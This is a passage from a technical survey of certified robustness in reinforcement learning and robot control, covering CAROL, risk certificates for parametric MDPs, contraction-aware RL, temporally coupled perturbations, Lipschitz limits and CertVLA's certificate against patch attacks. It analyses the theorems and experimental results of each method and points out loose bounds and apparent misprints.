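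To certify the policy, CAROL draws a starting state and treats it as a box, a set with one interval for each component of the state. At each step it widens the box by the allowed observation error and passes the result through the policy, which gives a box of possible actions. It then passes the state box and the action box through the learned model and widens the predicted box by the model's error, ε_E. It also computes the lowest possible reward over each step's boxes. The sum of these rewards is a lower bound on the return from that starting state, and averaging over N starting states gives an estimate R̂ of the worst-case return. Each run uses one random draw of the environment's noise, which shifts the box without widening it, so R̂ assumes a worst-case attacker but only averages over the noise.

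Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task. The state starts at 1, the next state is s + a plus zero-mean Gaussian noise, and the reward is s + a. The policy sets a equal to the observed state, which may be off by up to 0.5. Without observation errors, the rewards average 2 and 4, for an average return of 6. With errors, the first action lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the first reward and the average second state both lie in [1.5, 2.5]. On average, the second action then lies in [1, 3] and the second reward in [2.5, 5.5], so the average return is at least 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.

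The bound is exact in this task. The average return is 6 + 3e₀ + e₁, where e₀ and e₁ are the two observation errors, and it reaches 4 when both are −0.5. Boxes work well here because the policy amplifies errors, so the lowest state and the lowest action occur together. The cart's policy corrects errors, so its boxes are much too wide. This is a drawback of boxes, because correcting errors is most of what a good controller does.

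### The theorem and its model-error term

The model may be wrong by more than ε_E, so R̂ alone is not a guarantee. Yang and colleagues assume that the error at each step stays within ε_E with probability at least 1 − δ_E. Their theorem states that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true worst-case return over T steps is at least

R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) · C,

where Var is the variance of the lower bound from one run. The first subtraction allows for sampling. With 25 starting states, the number in the experiments, and 95 per cent confidence, it comes to 0.89 standard deviations. The second allows for steps where the model is further off. The experiments set 1 − δ_E to 0.9, so the chance that all steps stay within ε_E may be as low as 35 per cent over 10 steps and 12 per cent over 20. The theorem then subtracts 65 or 88 per cent of C.

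C bounds the damage when the model is further off than ε_E, and it depends on how fast an error in the state grows. The printed formula uses L_E · L_π as the growth factor, where L_E measures how steeply the predicted next state depends on the state and action, and L_π how steeply the action depends on the state. This leaves out the direct effect of an error in the state on the next state. If s′ = s + a and a = 0.5s, then L_E is 1 and L_π is 0.5, so the formula implies that errors halve at each step, when they actually grow by half. A safe factor is L_E(1 + L_π), which is 1.5 in this case. With a reward of s + a and a largest model error of 0.1, C over ten steps is 2.4 with the printed factor and 31 with the safe one.

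The assumption about model error is also hard to check. It must hold at every state and action, but the experiments set ε_E so that 90 per cent of prediction errors on recorded transitions fell below it. An attacker may steer the robot into states that are rare in the recordings, where the model is probably worse. The theorem also assumes that the environment's noise is Gaussian and doesn't depend on the state or action, which rules out a floor that is slippery in some places.

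### What CAROL certified

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant). They trained the policies against observation errors of up to 0.05 or 0.075 per component, but computed the certificates for errors of up to 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller. For the certified values, they published R̂ divided by the number of steps, without making the theorem's two subtractions.

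At short horizons, CAROL had higher certified values than MBPO, the algorithm it builds on, which trains with a learned model but no robustness penalty. CAROL's values fell as the horizon grew. It no longer gave a good guarantee at 10 steps for Ant and at 20 for HalfCheetah, while a full episode has 1,000. When Yang and colleagues assumed a perfect model, the values rose and Walker2d kept a reasonable guarantee for longer, but the values still generally fell with the horizon. Model error is therefore not the main obstacle. The attacker's influence and the excess width of the boxes both accumulate over time. CAROL's training penalty also covered only one step, so it did not directly discourage growth over ten steps.

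To compare CAROL with other robust policies, the group trained five more models on data from random policies and used them to certify every policy. CAROL's values fell slightly but still exceeded those of the PPO agents of Zhang and colleagues and of RadialRL, whose training limits the effect of an error at a single step.

Tests over full episodes gave very different results from the certificates. The attack in these tests searches for the observation that changes the action most, within the larger error limits from training.

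| Task | MBPO: no attack / attack | Zhang and colleagues' PPO: no attack / attack | CAROL: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 3,784 / 3,774 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 5,697 / 5,362 |

In Ant, CAROL's policy kept 94 per cent of its reward for a whole episode under attack, yet its certificate was already poor at ten steps with much smaller errors. Yang and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the gap, loose bounds and a weak attack, and both may contribute.

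CAROL's adversary perturbs only observations. The certificate also depends on the model of the dynamics and its error, but Yang and colleagues leave changes to the environment for future work. The rollout could already cover some of these changes. If a heavier load moves the next state by at most ρ at every step, widening each predicted box by ε_E + ρ instead of ε_E includes all the resulting trajectories, although the boxes would grow even faster.

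### Environments drawn at random

Other methods start from the physical quantities that change, such as wind or friction. In a parametric MDP, a parameter θ determines all the transition probabilities. For a drone that faces a different wind each day, θ might be the wind's strength and direction. Taking the worst case over all winds can make a policy needlessly cautious.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, assume instead that each environment is a random draw from an unknown distribution. They certify that, in a new environment from the same distribution, the policy's performance falls below a level J with probability at most ε. The method must account for two kinds of uncertainty, because only a sample of environments is available and each one is known only through recorded trajectories.

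They split the sampled environments into two groups and train the policy on the first. In each environment of the second group, they count how often each action led from one state to another and turn the counts into an interval for every transition probability. Together the intervals form an interval MDP, a simple kind of robust MDP. The worst-case equation then gives a lower bound on the policy's performance in that environment. Each bound is correct with probability at least 0.9999, and J is the lowest bound.

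The interval for each transition must hold with very high probability, because a single wrong interval could invalidate the bound. The drone task has 86,912 transitions. Dividing the allowed probability of error among them makes each interval extend about 6.1 standard errors on either side, instead of the usual 2. If several transitions depend on θ in the same way, the method can pool their counts and needs fewer, narrower intervals.

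Scenario optimization, a theory of how well a solution that satisfies randomly drawn constraints will satisfy new ones, is used to extend the result from the sampled environments to new ones. If the performance in each of N environments were known exactly, the chance that more than a fraction ε of all environments have lower performance than the worst in the sample would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For N = 300 and 99 per cent confidence, this gives ε = 1.5 per cent. CORE-RL's acceptance test uses the same calculation, with episodes in place of environments.

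But some of the lower bounds may be wrong. The probability that all 300 are correct is only 97 per cent, below the required confidence of 99 per cent. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow for a few wrong bounds and count those environments as failures. Allowing for one raises the risk limit to 2.2 per cent, and the published limit of 2.7 per cent corresponds to allowing for two.

| Task | Measure | Lowest true performance in the sample | Certified level | Risk limit | Share of 1,000 new environments below the level |
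|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Chance of reaching the goal safely | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Chance of reaching the goal safely | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | Chance of reaching the goal | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Betting game | Expected reward | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |

The drone's certificate contains three probabilities. On a day that meets the guarantee, the drone reaches its goal without hitting an obstacle at least 71 per cent of the time. At most 2.7 per cent of days fail to meet the guarantee, and the whole statement holds with 99 per cent confidence. Ignoring the worst few environments raises the guaranteed performance level but also the risk. With the ten worst ignored, the risk limit was 7.5 per cent, and 5.7 per cent of observed days failed to meet the guarantee.

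The certified levels are very close to the true ones, partly because the experiments used a million trajectories in each environment. That is feasible in a simulator, but Schnitzer and colleagues compare sampling a real environment to taking the drone outside on a new day. The guarantee also requires that the sampled environments be independent and that the deployment environment come from the same distribution, so a certificate from summer flights does not cover winter flights. The interval method requires a finite list of states and actions, and knowledge of which transitions are possible.

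The risk calculation also works without the interval MDPs, using any lower bound on performance that has a stated confidence. Such a bound can come from running the policy many times in each environment. This makes the calculation suitable for large neural policies, although Schnitzer and colleagues note that these black-box tests usually work only for tasks of limited length.

*PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) approximates how performance depends on the parameters by fitting a simple function to performance at sampled parameter values. The fit is guaranteed to be close except on a small share of the parameter space. The method can do this for a fixed policy and then search the fitted function for the best or worst parameters. The search result is guaranteed only if performance changes with the parameters no faster than a known rate.

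Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, fit a polynomial for each of several requirements, such as reliability and delay in a network. For a quadratic in two parameters, 465 sampled values are enough for 99 per cent confidence that the fit is within its stated margin on at least 95 per cent of the parameter space. The fits with this guarantee had large coefficients and generalized poorly, so the experiments used a modified fit without the guarantee and checked it on new samples. They evaluate each requirement under the worst possible choice of actions, so the result describes the system under any policy and can be much too pessimistic for a particular trained one.

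### Making errors shrink

A policy that corrects errors can have a guarantee that does not get worse with time. Suppose changed physics adds up to 0.1 to the cart's deviation at each step, and the policy halves the earlier deviation at each step. The total deviation is then at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ⋯ = 0.2, however long the episode. A system is contracting if any two trajectories that follow the same reference path approach each other exponentially, for example if the distance between them halves at each step.

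For most robots, the ordinary distance between two trajectories may grow before it shrinks. Contraction theory therefore uses a weighted distance, √(δxᵀMδx), where δx is the difference between the two states and the matrix M may vary with the state. If M's eigenvalues lie between m and m̄ and the weighted distance shrinks at rate λ, the ordinary distance after time t is at most √(m̄/m) · e^(−λt) times its starting value.

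*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran, 2025) uses this idea to train robots to follow a path. Its algorithm, CARL, learns a model of the dynamics and a network that outputs M. It then trains the policy with PPO, using the reward 1/(1 + δxᵀMδx), where δx is now the robot's deviation from the path. The reward is 1 on the path and falls towards 0 as the robot moves away from it.

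Cho and colleagues' robustness theorem uses conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a limit on the next one. For each recorded trajectory not used to train the model, they take the largest error the model makes at any time. They add one infinite error to this list, to allow for the new trajectory, and call the list's 95th percentile Q. If the new trajectory is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, its largest model error is at most Q with probability at least 95 per cent. Q is finite only if there are at least 19 recorded trajectories.

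If a policy is contracting, a limit on model error gives a limit on tracking error. In the weighted distance, the theorem's long-run limit is √m̄ · Q/λ. However, the printed theorem divides the square root of the summed squared deviations over κ steps by κ, when averaging requires dividing by √κ. For a robot that is always one metre off the path, the printed quantity is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000, and it tends to zero. Any robot that stays within a limited area would therefore satisfy the printed bound. With √κ, the theorem gives a useful limit on the root-mean-square deviation.

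Even the corrected limit can be loose. The targets in the experiments were λ = 0.5 and eigenvalues of M between 0.1 and 10. If the policy and M meet these targets, the ordinary root-mean-square deviation is at most 20Q, so the limit for a model error of 0.1 metres per second is 2 metres.

The theorem also rests on three conditions that are difficult to verify. A contracting policy must exist for the learned M, but training only penalizes violations at sampled states and doesn't rule them out elsewhere. The recorded trajectories must be exchangeable with those of this contracting policy, although other controllers usually produced them. And the policy that CARL learns must have a lower total tracking error than the contracting policy. The theorem doesn't require anyone to construct the contracting policy, so it may not be available for comparison.

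Cho and colleagues compared CARL with C3M, which learns M and a contracting policy directly from the dynamics model, and with ordinary PPO. For a simulated vertical-takeoff aircraft, the total tracking error over an episode was 7.5 for CARL, 12.7 for PPO and 29.6 for C3M. For a simulated car, CARL and C3M performed about equally with a good dynamics model. When the model was trained only on states near the reference paths, C3M's error rose from 1.06 to 10.8 and CARL's from 1.07 to 1.47. CARL's error probably rose less because CARL uses the model only to learn M and trains the policy in the simulator.

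CARL also followed the path best on three real robots: a small wheeled robot, a drone with flapping wings, and a six-legged walker with 18 joints. All three methods had large errors on the drone, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the gap between the simulator and the real machine. They compared the methods' tracking errors with one another but not with the theorem's limit.

### Training against changed physics

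Robust MDPs are also a popular basis for training policies that have no certificate. Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, trains a policy against a KL set around the simulator's rule. It uses the fact that the lowest expected value in the set equals the maximum, over all τ > 0, of

−(1/τ) log E[exp(−τV)] − ε/τ,

where V is the value of the next state and the expectation uses the simulator's own rule. One network predicts a good τ at each step. RAPO also trains on a collection of simulators with different physical settings, and draws more often on those where the policy does badly.

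Any τ gives a valid lower bound if V and the expectation are exact, but in RAPO V comes from a network that is still learning, and the expectation is estimated from a small sample of next states. Because the logarithm is concave, the sampled formula overestimates the bound on average, which can invalidate the guarantee. The theory also describes the optimal policy for the robust MDP, which PPO may not find.

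The tests are nevertheless encouraging. Kim and Sreenath trained a simulated Walker2d with its mass, inertia, friction and motor strength between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values, and tested it between 0.5 and 1.5 times. RAPO matched ordinary PPO inside the training range and did much better outside it. In a second task, a drone had to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kilograms and cables of up to half a metre, and the test used 0.5 kilograms and one metre, with disturbances up to twice as strong. The PPO policy crashed in 40 per cent of test episodes, while the RAPO policy never crashed. RAPO's average error was 9.4 centimetres, compared with 18.2 for PPO in the episodes without a crash.

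If the drone completes 20 test episodes without crashing, its crash rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and this bound applies only to the load, cable and range of disturbances tested. To certify the drone for other loads, a tester could draw 300 combinations of load and cable length at random, fly many simulated episodes with each, and apply the risk calculation of Schnitzer and colleagues.

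## Disturbances and actions that are linked across time

Most of the perturbation sets so far allow the error at one step to be unrelated to the error at the next. For example, a camera could be two centimetres too far left and, a tenth of a second later, two centimetres too far right. Real faults usually persist from one step to the next, as when a camera is mounted crookedly or someone leaves a sticker on a table.

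Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, define temporally coupled perturbations by two limits. The attacker adds an error pₜ to the observation or the action at every step, subject to

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

The first limit, ε, is an ordinary per-step budget, and the second, ε̄, restricts how much the error can change between steps. With ε = 0.05 and ε̄ = 0.005, an error in a single measurement needs at least 20 steps to move from −0.05 to 0.05. With ε̄ = 0, the error is a constant offset. A change limit of 2ε or more has no effect, because two errors within the per-step budget are never more than 2ε apart.

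### Training against coupled attacks

Liang and colleagues' training method, GRAD, treats robustness as a game between a population of agents and a population of attackers. In each round, it finds a mixture of agents and a mixture of attackers such that neither side would gain by switching to another member of its population. It then trains a new agent against the attacker mixture and a new attacker against the agent mixture, and adds each to its own population.

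The tests used five simulated robots, usually with ε̄ = ε/5, and each finished policy faced newly trained attackers. Under coupled observation attacks, GRAD's average reward was 45 per cent higher than that of the strongest alternative. When the attacker disturbed the actions of Humanoid, a simulated human figure, GRAD led by 40 per cent under coupled attacks and by 17 per cent under independent ones. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics processor for the simpler robots and 40 for Ant and Humanoid.

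Such tests can be far from the worst case. The coupled attack did well at ε̄ = 0.02 against a policy trained with WocaR-PPO, an earlier robust training method, but the policy's reward rose as the limit was loosened further. A looser limit allows every attack that a tighter one does, so loosening it cannot raise the worst-case reward. The attackers with looser limits must therefore have missed stronger attacks that were available to them. Liang and colleagues suggest that a tight limit helps training by leaving the attacker fewer choices to search.

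GRAD proves no bound for the policy it produces. Its convergence theorem covers finite episodes with a fixed number of discrete actions, whereas the robots in the tests have continuous actions. The proof also assumes that each newly trained attacker is within a known margin of the most damaging one possible. Deep reinforcement learning does not supply this margin. If it were known, subtracting it from the reward under the newest attacker would give a return certificate.

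Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study agents that must also keep a cost low, for example the cost of entering a hazardous area. In their version of the attack, the change limit grows with the errors:

ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖.

If the limit starts at ε/5 and α is 0.1, full-size errors raise it to 2ε after 18 steps, and from then on the errors are no longer coupled.

TCRL trains a network to estimate the worst-case cost without training an attacker. The underlying equation is

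Q(s,a) = E[c(s,a) + γ max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′,a′)],

where c is the immediate cost and Ω(s′) contains every action the policy might choose when its observation of s′ is off by up to ε. The equation puts no limit on how fast the error changes. An exact solution would therefore certify the cost against independent errors, and so against coupled ones too. But TCRL fits a network to samples, and the network's estimate may be too low. The printed training target also takes the minimum over Ω(s′), which would estimate the cost under the most helpful error. This may be a misprint.

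Xu and colleagues tested a ball and a car that had to circle a hazard or run between two boundaries. Each cell below gives the reward, then the cost. The last column gives results under an attack that maximizes cost with no limit on how fast the errors change.

| Task | Ordinary training, coupled attack | TCRL, no attack | TCRL, coupled attack | TCRL, cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 631 / 75.4 | 669 / 0 | 709 / 3.8 | 754 / 15.6 |
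| Ball, run | 1,058 / 241.5 | 1,032 / 0 | 1,155 / 1.6 | 1,155 / 6.6 |
| Car, circle | 151 / 2.7 | 161 / 0 | 177 / 2.4 | 178 / 7.6 |
| Car, run | 684 / 30.8 | 760 / 0 | 900 / 0.2 | 862 / 0.7 |

TCRL kept costs far below those of ordinary training in three of the four tasks, but the coupled attack was weak against it. The attacker tries to minimize the reward minus λ times the cost, with λ below 1. In every task the attack raised the reward by more than it raised the cost, so the attacker would have met its objective better by leaving the observations alone. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the cautious strategy that TCRL learns, but this does not explain why a worst-case attacker would help the agent. The cost attack also harmed safety more than the coupled attack did in all four tasks. Like GRAD, TCRL trains against coupled attacks but has no proven bound for the resulting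 policy.

### What an independent worst case covers

A certificate that holds for every sequence of errors of size ε, with each error chosen independently, also holds for sequences whose errors are coupled across time, because these are a subset. How loose the certificate is for coupled errors depends on how the closed loop responds to a lasting error.

The cart from the previous section is meant to halve its distance s to a mark at each step, but its sensor has an error e of up to 0.5. A constant error of 0.5 leaves the cart 0.5 from the mark in the long run, and no other sequence of errors leaves it farther away. Since this worst-case error never changes, the change limit makes no difference for this policy.

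If the cart instead overcorrects, with a = −1.5(s + e), then s′ = −0.5s − 1.5e. Errors that switch sign at every step now reinforce each other and can drive the cart almost 1.5 from the mark. If the cart starts on the mark, a constant error of 0.5 never takes it more than 0.75 away, and it settles at a distance of 0.5. For a sensor with this constant error, even an exact certificate for independent errors would overstate the long-run deviation by a factor of three.

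A tighter calculation has to keep track of the last error, since this determines which errors are possible next. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, do this for slowly changing dynamics. Their example is a pendulum whose mass and rod length form a vector ψ. They let ψ change by at most L per step and treat it as part of the state. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value satisfies

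V(s,ψ) = min over ‖b‖ ≤ L of E[r + γV(s′, ψ + b)],

and repeated application of the right-hand side converges to the solution. The same device works for coupled observation errors, with the last error p in place of ψ. In a small environment with known transitions, it gives an exact return certificate, even if the policy itself cannot observe ψ or p.

This method requires many more states. For example, dividing each of three physical parameters into ten values multiplies the number of states by 1,000. But it avoids the worse problem of solving a robust MDP with arbitrary links between its transition probabilities. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that this problem is strongly NP-hard and that the usual convergent equations do not exist for it.

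Zouitine and colleagues also used slow changes to train neural-network policies. They scored the policies on a scale where ordinary training is 0 and M2TD3, a robust method that allows sudden changes, is 1. In testing, a learned attacker could move the parameters by 0.001 of their range per step. Across five simulated robots, a version of M2TD3 that was trained on slow changes and did not observe the parameters scored 2.9 on average. At the worst fixed parameter values it scored 1.02, about as robust as M2TD3. These are test results, and the policies have no certificate.

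### Constant offsets and episode budgets

An ℓ₂ budget over a whole episode is a poor model of lasting faults, such as a crooked camera. A constant offset of 0.05 in one measurement has an ℓ₂ norm of 0.05√T over T steps, which is 0.5 after 100 steps and 1.0 after 400. A certificate for 400 steps therefore has to cover twice the budget of one for 100 steps, although the fault is the same size. It also has to cover attacks that a crooked camera cannot cause, such as a single jump of 1.0.

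The formula in Policy Smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, assumes exactly such a jump at the first step as its worst case. The reward bounds that Wu and colleagues obtain by smoothing whole trajectories have the same problem, because they also depend on a total budget.

A different kind of noise would suit a constant offset better. Suppose the agent draws one Gaussian noise vector at the start of the episode and adds it to every observation. A constant offset then shifts one noise vector instead of hundreds, so the bound for a single prediction applies to the whole episode:

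P(win with offset u) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖u‖₂/σ).

The table assumes an offset of 0.05, σ = 0.5 and an agent that wins 95 per cent of its noisy episodes.

| Steps | Budget used | Guaranteed wins, fresh noise at each step | Guaranteed wins, one noise vector per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 74% | 94% |
| 400 | 1.00 | 36% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 6% | 94% |

The agent may find it harder to win 95 per cent of episodes with lasting noise, because it cannot average the noise out over time. But the noise can also be much smaller, and with σ = 0.1 and the same win rate, the guarantee is still 87 per cent. This guarantee covers only offsets that stay constant and do not depend on the noise, so an error that drifts even slowly needs another proof.

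Universal perturbations of image classifiers are a close parallel to disturbances that are linked across time. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) defines a universal perturbation as a single change that is likely to fool the classifier when added to any image. Suppose the classifier misclassifies one image only if the change is above 0.3 and another only if it is below −0.3. Checking each image separately shows that both can be misclassified, but no single change can cause both errors.

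In *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, Banerjee and Singh (2024) reduce this kind of looseness by tracking how several runs of the same network depend on one another, in the hidden layers as well as at the input. A crooked camera also adds the same error to many inputs, but a policy's inputs are not fixed in advance, because the error changes the robot's actions and therefore what it sees next.

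### Smooth actions and insensitivity to noise

Actions can also be linked across time. A policy acts smoothly if its action changes little from one step to the next, which reduces wear on the motors and saves energy. Smoothness differs from insensitivity to noise, which means that a slightly different observation at a given moment would have led to nearly the same action. A policy can react strongly to small errors and still act smoothly while its observations are accurate.

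*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two properties are related. Its method, CATS, penalizes the squared difference between the policy's actions at consecutive states. The penalty starts at zero and grows steadily during training, so the agent can first learn what earns reward. Across five tasks and two training algorithms, CATS lowered a score for rapid changes in the action by 63 per cent on average without a significant loss of reward.

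The penalty also makes policies less sensitive to noise, although it never compares the actions for two slightly different observations of the same state. If two states u and v can both lead to s′, the penalty pulls their actions towards the action at s′, and therefore towards each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the actions at such pairs is at most twice the average penalty. The proof uses the fact that the actions at states leading to s′ are at least as close, in mean square, to their own average as to the action at s′.

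This theorem concerns averages over the states the policy visits, so it does not certify robustness to noise. A single bad observation can have a large effect without changing the average much. If every state has only one possible predecessor, u and v are always the same state, and the theorem gives no information. Ahn and colleagues expect that nearby states often share possible successors, and their tests support this. In all but one setting, CATS was about as insensitive to noise as several methods that penalize sensitivity directly.

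Their noise tests also show why the distinction matters. In Hopper, trained with the SAC algorithm, CATS lowered the score for rapid changes from 1.51 to 0.26 when observations were accurate. With random errors of up to half of each measurement's usual standard deviation, the same policy lost most of that smoothness and scored 1.43, though it was still smoother than the ordinary policy, which scored 2.50 under the same noise.

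### A limit on how fast the action changes

A proof that the action changes slowly needs a limit on the policy's sensitivity. A policy has Lipschitz constant L if ‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all observations x and y. With observation errors pₜ and pₜ₊₁ at two consecutive steps,

‖aₜ₊₁ − aₜ‖ ≤ L‖(sₜ₊₁ + pₜ₊₁) − (sₜ + pₜ)‖ ≤ L(‖Δs‖ + ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖),

where Δs is the change in the true state. Independent errors can differ by up to 2ε and coupled ones by up to ε̄, so

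independent errors: ‖aₜ₊₁ − aₜ‖ ≤ L(‖Δs‖ + 2ε),

coupled errors: ‖aₜ₊₁ − aₜ‖ ≤ L(‖Δs‖ + ε̄).

With L = 5, ‖Δs‖ = 0.02, ε = 0.05 and ε̄ = 0.005, these limits are 0.6 and 0.125. If a motor can follow changes of up to 0.2 per step, only the second limit is small enough to prove that it can keep up.

A constant offset does not raise the limit, which stays at 0.1 in this example. But it can still shift every action by up to Lε = 0.25, so a robot may move smoothly in the wrong direction. The limit also depends on how much the state changes under attack, which has to come from knowledge of the machine, such as its top speed.

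A network's weights give an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) multiplies the spectral norms of the layers (the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector) and notes that the product can be a loose upper bound. For the small gripper network from the first section, the product is about 3.26 and the true constant is 2.24. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) controls the weights to give the network a chosen constant, which provides a certificate against bounded observation errors.

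Other methods only penalize high sensitivity during training, which does not prove a limit on it. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots used such penalties mainly to reduce oscillation.

Speed limits are easier to meet than acceleration limits. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, study policies that imitate recorded demonstrations and plan a sequence of joint positions from one observation. If an error in the robot's measured joint positions moves each planned position by at most m, two consecutive positions can move in opposite directions, so the planned speed changes by at most 2m/Δt. Acceleration depends on three positions, with the middle one counted twice, so it changes by at most 4m/Δt². With m = 0.001 radians and steps of 0.05 seconds, speed changes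 by at most 0.04 radians per second and acceleration by at most 1.6 radians per second squared. Park and Lee assume the sensitivity that determines m, so their result is a condition for safe motion and does not certify a particular trained network.

### CertVLA: patches limited by area

A printed sticker in a robot's view is a lasting disturbance that an ℓₚ ball describes poorly, because the sticker can change a few hundred pixels completely. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the area that the disturbance can change. Its certificate covers vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. At each query, the model plans a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and the robot carries out the first h of them before the next query.

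The attacker may replace all the pixels in one region of each camera image with any content, as long as the region fits in a square P pixels wide. The region can move between queries. Certified defences against patches already existed for image classifiers, but most defences for VLA models come without a proof. For example, *Detect and Suppress* (2026) alters the model's internal representations while the model runs. It also reports that compressing or blurring the image gives only limited protection.

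CertVLA builds on PatchCleanser, a defence for image classifiers that covers parts of the image with square masks. If the masks are M pixels wide and placed every s pixels, any patch of width P ≤ M − s + 1 lies entirely under at least one of them. For example, masks 75 pixels wide and placed every 38 pixels fully cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

The robot cannot identify which mask covers the patch, so it compares predictions. It applies mask i and computes a chunk Aᵢ, called the anchor. It then adds each mask j in turn and computes Aᵢⱼ from the image with both masks. One of the second masks, j*, hides the whole patch. The image with masks i and j* is therefore the same as it would be without the attack, so a deterministic model gives the same chunk. If the anchor is close to Aᵢⱼ for every j, it must be close to this attack-free chunk, whichever mask j* is.

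### Measuring whether two chunks agree

Image classifiers can require the same label from every masked image, but continuous actions almost never match exactly. CertVLA therefore measures the distance between a chunk A and an anchor B by

d(A,B) = average of |A − B| / η(B),

taken over the h actions the robot will carry out and all their components. Here η(B) is the distance from B's value to the far end of that component's range. If a component ranges from −1 to 1 and the anchor's value is 0.5, then η is 1.5, and a change to 0.2 counts as 0.2. The average can hide a large error in one component. With eight actions of seven components each, changing one value by the largest possible amount gives a distance of only 1/56, or about 0.018.

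Some pairs of masks hide more useful parts of the scene than others, so they change the action more even without an attack. Lu and colleagues record the distances for each pair in attack-free episodes and take the 95th percentile as the pair's normal scale, Qᵢⱼ. Each pair's score is zᵢⱼ = d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ)/Qᵢⱼ, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

An anchor is acceptable if its score is at most a threshold τ for every choice of second mask. In this example with three masks, the diagonal scores are zero because applying the same mask a second time changes nothing.

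| Anchor | Second mask 1 | Second mask 2 | Second mask 3 | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.1 |

The query can pass if τ is at least 0.9, because anchor 2 is then acceptable. An episode needs an acceptable anchor at every query, so its score is

S = max over queries of min over anchors i of max over second masks j of zᵢⱼ.

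If the best anchor at the next query has a largest score of 1.3 and the episode then ends, S is 1.3.

Conformal calibration sets τ from the scores of n further attack-free episodes. For a chosen α, τ is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. If these episodes are exchangeable with a new attack-free one, the new episode passes with probability at least 1 − α. A smaller α raises τ, which lets more episodes pass but also allows a larger difference between the anchor and the attack-free chunk.

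The main experiments used α = 0.5, which allows half of all attack-free episodes to go without a certificate. This probability concerns only how often certificates are issued. Once an anchor has passed every check, it is certain to be linked to an attack-free chunk.

### The guarantee for a query and for an episode

The first theorem covers one query. If the anchor passes, the chunk the robot carries out is within τ(Qᵢⱼ* + ϵ) of an attack-free prediction, where ϵ is the tiny constant. The second theorem extends this bound to an episode in which every query passes. The extension requires no model of the environment and holds against an adaptive attacker who moves the patch between queries, since each check starts from the image the robot receives.

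But at each query, the second theorem compares the robot's chunk with what the model would have planned from the same position without the patch, not with the chunk from an episode that had no attack. If small differences have already moved the gripper ten centimetres from its usual path, the comparison starts from there. The attack-free prediction also comes from an image with two masks on it, which might hide the cup the robot is supposed to lift, so the robot could pass every check and still miss the cup.

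Task success follows only under a further condition, which Lu and colleagues call dual-mask rollout correctness. The robot must succeed in every episode where each chunk is close enough to some attack-free prediction with two masks. This condition assumes most of what a certificate of success would have to prove. Successful tests can make it more plausible but cannot prove it for every possible episode.

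An attacker may also prevent certification. When there is no attack, calibration makes it likely that some anchor passes, but a patch can disturb the prediction for any anchor whose mask does not cover it. If no anchor passes, the robot carries out the anchor with the lowest score so far and marks the episode as uncertified. The guarantee therefore applies only to episodes that have passed, and does not ensure in advance that an episode will pass.

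### Results in simulation and on a robot

Lu and colleagues tested four VLA models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The attacks used either patches or adversarial textures on objects. In the table, "success" is the share of episodes in which the defended robot completed its task, and "certified success" is the share in which it also passed every check.

| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified success | Texture: success | Texture: certified success |
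|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, trained further with two masks | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π₀ | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π₀.₅ | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The averages hide large differences between groups of tasks. Under patch attacks, π₀ completed 82 per cent of the tasks that tested spatial relations, but only 36 per cent of those episodes were certified successes.

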